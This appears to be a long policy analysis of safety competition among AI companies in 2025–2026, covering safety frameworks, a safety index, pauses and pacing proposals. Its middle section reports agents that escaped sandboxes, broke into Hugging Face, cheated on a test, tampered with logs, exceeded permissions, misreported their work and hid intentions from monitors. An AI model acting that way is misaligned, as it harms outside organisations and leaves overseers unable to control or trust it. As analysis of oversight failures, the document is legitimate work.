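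For Meta and xAI, the governments' deadline for publishing safety frameworks probably mattered more than Anthropic's example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five frontier developers, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI produced a draft on the day it opened. If they had been copying Anthropic to win customers, they would have had no reason to wait for the summit. xAI's draft covered only models it hadn't begun to develop, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version, which came out in August.

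The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can argue that they remain free to set the thresholds, but clauses that let a company go ahead because its rivals have already done so are hard to reconcile with a promise that all five companies signed.

AI companies can copy exceptions from each other's safety policies as easily as they copy good practices. Anthropic's policy had an exception based on rivals' behavior from October 2024. In February 2025 Google wrote that its use of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its own clause two months later. The three companies faced the same problem and may have reached the same idea independently, but each new exception makes it easier for the next company to defend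 its own.

The companies have also occasionally tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to released models with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Claude or better. In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more but made more mistakes.

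Comparisons like this could make companies compete on safety, because a rival has a strong reason to look hard for faults. But these models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a launch. Rivalry caused friction even during the project. Around the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

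The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a rough measure of whether the field is improving. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators, partly by sending the companies a questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework, record on current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI. The index averages the grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

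| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

All five companies improved over the year, and OpenAI more than halved its gap with Anthropic, which is consistent with a race to the top among the leaders. Meta and xAI ended the year slightly further behind Anthropic than they started, so Anthropic's example did little to raise their scores. Some of the apparent progress may come from changes to the indicators and the expert panel. The panel also rewards companies for publishing information, which favours those that write long policies.

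In December 2025, no company got better than a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. The race to the top hasn't got very far on the most serious danger. These grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

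The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 signatories. They included Nobel laureates in economics and physics, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this range to wording vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Agreement among people with such different views is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but not that they agree on what it should do instead.

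*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges the organisers made. The first is that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company's prospectus supports this charge, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.

Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping its promise to pause. The charge that it did so "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new version with an explanation and keeps a public list of changes.

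The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, including ones in California and New York. The company had already defended itself on a related point in October, after someone leaked a federal bill it had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that the draft fell well short of such a standard.

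None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, and the statement doesn't claim that it is. The organisers say they singled it out because it alone sells itself as a safety company, which is a fair reason to criticise its marketing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, and one of xAI's founders signed the statement. But so did David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two of the experts behind the index that ranks Anthropic first. Signing the statement is consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic earned only a C+.

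Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The National asked for comment. At the Nasdaq the next day, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This was the nearest thing to an answer, though he didn't present it as one. In an interview, he compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200, and chooses to go 90.

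Taken literally, Amodei's pledge goes further than Anthropic's written policy. It makes no exception for when a rival is equally advanced but careless about safety, a case the policy leaves open. But he named no threshold or test, so outsiders cannot tell from his speech what would make the company stop.

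## The pauses and delayed releases of 2026

Before Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work in 2026 after their own agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Game theorists disagree about what happens when a leading company slows down during a race, and these pauses are the closest thing so far to a real-world test.

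### How agents reached outside systems

The largest known incident began with a security test at OpenAI. To measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, the company switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI reports that agents began getting around those controls on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this.

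The agents were trying to pass the test and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary of the report, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

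OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. OpenAI resumed the security tests two days later, and agents were on the internet again the next day. It didn't notice the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

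Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations since April during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions misbehaviour by Google's AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number probably includes many minor incidents as well as serious break-ins.

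### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

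The break-in wasn't the only reason. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated this highly, so it needed stronger safeguards while still in development. Its launch began on 3 September.

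OpenAI paused again on 20 September. A research model was tasked with identifying the author of a blog post, and its search tool didn't help. Through a configuration error, the model got limited internet access and used it to question a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and somebody cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

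This pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have thought the pause was still going on.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

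| What stopped | How long | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, between 20 July and 18 August | Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra |
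| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 |

Both companies kept doing some work despite the pauses. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its pause.

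### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had made the model less "lazy" about difficult tasks, but that a more persistent agent is also more likely to exceed the limits on what it may do.

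After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further instead of starting again, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of that generation.

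The extra time didn't produce a clearly safer model. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It also showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from software that monitors its reasoning. OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted what they refuse.

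Most of the improvement was in the safeguards around the model. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, strengthened the sandboxes and restricted access to versions with fewer limits. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved. The delay achieved a great deal if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse, but if the two are close, OpenAI may have released, with better monitoring, roughly the same model in November that it had considered unsafe in September.

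### What the pauses cost

OpenAI writes that the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. The pauses were too short to show up clearly in the rankings. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, a company that made no progress for that long would fall behind by about one point, well within the margin of error.

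OpenAI may have lost more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored halfway between them, it would have beaten Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and led for a few weeks until Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. By late November, OpenAI was level with Anthropic again on Epoch's index.

OpenAI could lose more computing time to its new monitoring than to both pauses. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. If that activity made up half of OpenAI's computing, which is a guess, the company would lose about 9 percent of its useful capacity, or 33 days' worth every year, for as long as the monitoring continued.

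There is little sign that customers or investors punished OpenAI. When Astra launched on 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals. But Astra's popularity was one explanation for Anthropic's slower growth that quarter, and in October OpenAI was still forecasting a large rise in revenue by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. According to Reuters, it had been seeking about $1.4 trillion in late September. Technology shares fell in between, however, and investors lowered their estimates for Anthropic too.

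### Did rivals slow down?

Rivals' releases suggest that they didn't slow down in response to OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on both models before OpenAI paused. If a rival slowed its training in response, the effect would appear in its releases in early 2027.

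OpenAI's pauses also gave rivals very little opportunity to respond. OpenAI announced the two-week August pause only after it had ended. The September pause had less than a week left when it became public, and rivals had no way to know when it ended. Neither pause is therefore a fair test of whether the race is a stag hunt.

Both companies did restrict their models' internet access. OpenAI resumed training in October with stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access about two weeks before OpenAI announced this change, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that completely cutting off data centres would be worth the burden for a company acting alone, because its researchers would practically have to move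 into them. OpenAI instead kept some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments.

Both companies probably reacted to their own accidents rather than copying each other, because each had embarrassing break-ins of its own. If so, the convergence doesn't show how a company responds to a rival's restraint.

### Real sacrifice or damage control?

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will accept a real setback for the sake of safety. Contrary to Armstrong's model, OpenAI held back its next flagship in a close race, six days after Anthropic had released a strong competitor. It acted on internal tests rather than a public accident. However, OpenAI had commercial reasons too, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A Senate hearing on rogue AI was also due that week.

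The events before the Hugging Face attack support the less flattering view that OpenAI acts only after public harm. When agents compromised only OpenAI's own systems, the company stopped the tests for about two days. After they broke into another company, it stopped much more of its work for much longer. One earlier decision counts against this view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its usual tests had missed. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The September pause also followed an incident that did little harm to anyone outside OpenAI, though by then politicians and the press were watching the company closely.

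Critics could say the pauses were too short to fix much. OpenAI's August rules told staff to stop a run if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, but stopping one in September took five times that long. When OpenAI later set its own agents to look for ways out, they found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August pause had not fixed those flaws. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

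Even so, the first pause helped OpenAI detect escapes faster. It took 11 days to notice that agents had got out in July, and less than 15 minutes in September. It is less clear how much the models themselves improved. In a test OpenAI built from the tasks in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations by UK AISI, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack. The Next Web reports rates of 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra may have learned to avoid situations like the July incident without becoming more careful in general.

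I think the evidence best fits a company that will make moderate sacrifices to avoid harm it would be blamed for. This is consistent with most of the race models. Even Tan's argument that warnings won't stop a company concerns shared catastrophes, so it doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's agents break into another business, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and loses trust, and it can avoid both by being careful even if Anthropic isn't. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". But the companies' response to it is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a danger they all shared.

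### What data would settle it

The most useful record would be a list of every serious internal warning at OpenAI since the start of 2026, with what staff did about each one. If OpenAI often stopped work over problems outsiders never heard about, it would be wrong to say that it pauses only after public harm. OpenAI has published a few such warnings, but they are not a fair sample because they come from its investigation into the causes of one attack.

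OpenAI could also publish GPT-6.1 Astra's test results beside those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would show what the delay achieved. Publishing how much computing power it used each day for frontier training between July and October would show how much work stopped. The same figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would show whether any of them slowed down, months earlier than their release dates would.

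Outsiders would learn the most if a company wrote down its conditions for restarting before it paused. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards are. Without stated conditions, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resumed training on 1 October because it had fixed the problem or because Anthropic had just released two new models.

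## Proposals that the companies slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work in 2026 without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. Between July and November, staff and leaders at several AI companies proposed plans for slowing down together, which they call pacing. The plans differ in what they would limit, and they mostly leave open what would happen to a company that refused.

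### From a staff letter to a three-step plan

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They also wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). Willison lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

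On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

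1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside reviewers get the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. **Coordination between companies in democratic countries.** The companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

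Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who has proposed a standards body for the industry, also expressed support.

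Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, but that was long before the pacing essay.

Later in September, Nvidia and all five frontier developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord makes it easier to check what companies do, but those checks don't by themselves slow development. By October, Altman was explaining to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

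### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, the models' architecture.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are less restrictive than those for METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic's pace, when the company could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR hasn't yet published a report under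 the new terms, so it's unclear how much difference they make.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage, and Anthropic was still in talks with Hugging Face in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes OpenAI's version of the arrangement at that time as a promise.

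Amodei's plan would rely mainly on embedded evaluators to catch cheating. If a company had agreed not to use a new model for research yet, an evaluator could compare its announcement with its internal records and talk to staff. But the companies choose their evaluators, and CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The restriction on architecture is also a problem for pacing, because a better architecture can speed up progress without more chips.

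Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can only publish its findings, which is useful mainly against a company that cares about its reputation.

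### Perplexity as a common measure

Evaluators also need to know what to check. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete measure on which to base limits. Pachocki did name one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, proposing limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In September he had described a newly pretrained model as "an alien mind" because its abilities are hard to predict.

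To calculate it, a company gives the model a text that wasn't in its training data. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining reduces the same error on the training text, so a lower score on new text means pretraining has worked better. The table shows OpenAI's log-perplexity scores and the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each implies for the correct token.

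| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki attributes most of the improvement in 2026 to long-term research and more computing power, and only a small part to automation. But he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example by developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

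Perplexity would show that a company had built a much stronger base model, even if the improvement came from better methods instead of more chips. But it wouldn't show whether that model could help someone make a weapon or would hide its intentions. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity with other tests.

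It also misses most of what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet the time horizon METR measures grew about 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

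Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and another's average five. Losses of 0.80 per token for the first and 1.00 for the second both equal 0.29 bits per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the test text is OpenAI's internal code, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

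An agreed limit would also give a company close to it a reason to want a high score, whereas companies now want a low one. The company could raise its score by training less on the kind of text in the test and making up for that later with reinforcement learning. Evaluators could catch some of this by testing the model on several texts the company hadn't seen.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A standards body like the one Hassabis wants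 could do the checking if the companies gave it access.

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure, but Anthropic hadn't published its own scores by early December. Mowshowitz suggests this may be because securities law restricts what Anthropic can publish until 14 December, after its stock-market listing.

### A cap on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to model the race, proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company can use for research. Computing power is easier to measure than ideas, and a company could still use the rest to serve its customers.

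Suppose a company uses half of its million chips for research, and a cap lowers that share to a quarter. The number of chips it uses for research falls from 500,000 to 250,000. If the company doubles its total every year, that number will be back at 500,000 after 12 months without breaking the cap.

Better methods would shorten the delay further. If they also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, the company's effective research capacity would grow sixfold a year, and it would make up the lost half in less than five months. To hold that growth to threefold, the cap would have to halve every year, from 25 percent to 12.5 and then 6.25. These invented numbers slightly understate the cap's effect, because a company with fewer chips for experiments would also find better methods more slowly.

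The easiest way to cheat would be to relabel research. If the company ran its research agents on another 100,000 chips and recorded this as ordinary office use, its real share would be 35 percent, not 25. An inspector would have to check what the agents were doing as well as the number of chips.

The proposals could work better together than separately. A perplexity limit accounts for improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute cap misses, and a compute cap slows reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit misses. The table compares the proposals. Its last two columns are partly inference, because the proposals leave much of that information unspecified.

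| Proposal | What it limits | Who would measure | How cheating could come to light | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | The signatories want new tools for this | Nothing |
| Amodei's first two steps | The rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Internal records, conversations with staff | Bad publicity, unless governments compel it |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other test scores | At present, each company | Repeat tests on unseen text | Nothing stated |
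| AI Futures Project's cap | The share of computing power used for research | An inspector with access to the records | Checks on what the chips were running | Depends on the agreement |

### Competition law

In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent it. US law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement to limit output without considering whether it had any benefits. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to release fewer models could look like such an agreement. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

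Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition was making their products unsafe.

Antitrust law is a good reason for the companies not to agree secretly on release dates, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because they can pace development in other ways. A company can slow itself down, publish its own scores or let in outside evaluators without any agreement with a rival. Companies can lobby together for a law, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a plan. Courts tend to weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, so limits written by a standards body would be easier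 to defend than a private deal. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need the government's support.

### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement also fails if a developer outside it catches up. Suppose the leaders halve their pace while a developer seven months behind, the average gap for Chinese models, continues at the original pace. That developer draws level after 14 months. By then the leaders are seven months behind where they would otherwise have been, so the agreement has added seven months for safety work.

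In this simple model, the time gained always equals the lead at the start, so a slowdown would gain the same seven months whether it was gentle and long or sharp and short. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would gain only weeks, because Google is close behind them. Amodei's extra year or two would require the followers to slow down as well. This helps explain why he wants global coordination and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, continued limits on chip sales to China.

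The model assumes that the followers' progress doesn't depend on the leaders. If followers advance partly by copying the leaders' methods or training on answers from the leaders' AI models, they would slow down too, and the agreement would gain more time.

### Who benefits from a slower race

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown in order to protect their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had earlier argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Amodei gives the critics some support by writing that coordinated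 pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. Under a fixed perplexity limit, the leaders would have to stop at the limit while the followers caught up, so a leader that supports such a limit is offering to give up part of its lead.

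A compute cap would favour companies that already have the most chips, since a smaller rival couldn't make up for its size by putting a larger share of its computing power into research. It would also suit Meta, which says most of its computing power serves users. If so, a cap of 50 percent might not affect it.

### Should one company stop alone?

Some of the people who build these models don't want to wait for an agreement. A few days before Amodei's September essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over the danger of AI. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to stop, even if competitors continue.

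The letter's signatories argued that no company or country can slow AI development on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds some merit in that objection. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, and wants every frontier developer to be willing to promise the same.

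Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't be, he writes, "we would stop". The disagreement inside the company is therefore mostly about how dangerous the next models are. An employee who thinks disaster is likely and a chief executive who thinks careful work can make the risk very small could both accept this principle but disagree about whether to stop now.

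In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic was taking alone, though the company had told investors in its prospectus that his September call did not describe its own timelines. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress.

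A six-week delay is a real concession, because it is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch's index, but it is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei says he wants. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent that morning, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost much, though index funds were due to buy the shares the same day.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need only six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the rule would delay progress by 84 days in total.

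Anthropic's rule makes more sense as a speed limit for the future. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds less than 8 percent to that time. But if self-improving AI could build its successor in two weeks, the wait would halve the pace. However quickly AI could build each generation, a 14-day wait would limit it to 26 a year, which would still be extremely fast progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require of every company would lower that limit to between four and six.

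Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. The essay does cite a larger sacrifice by Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, though he said so only in October.

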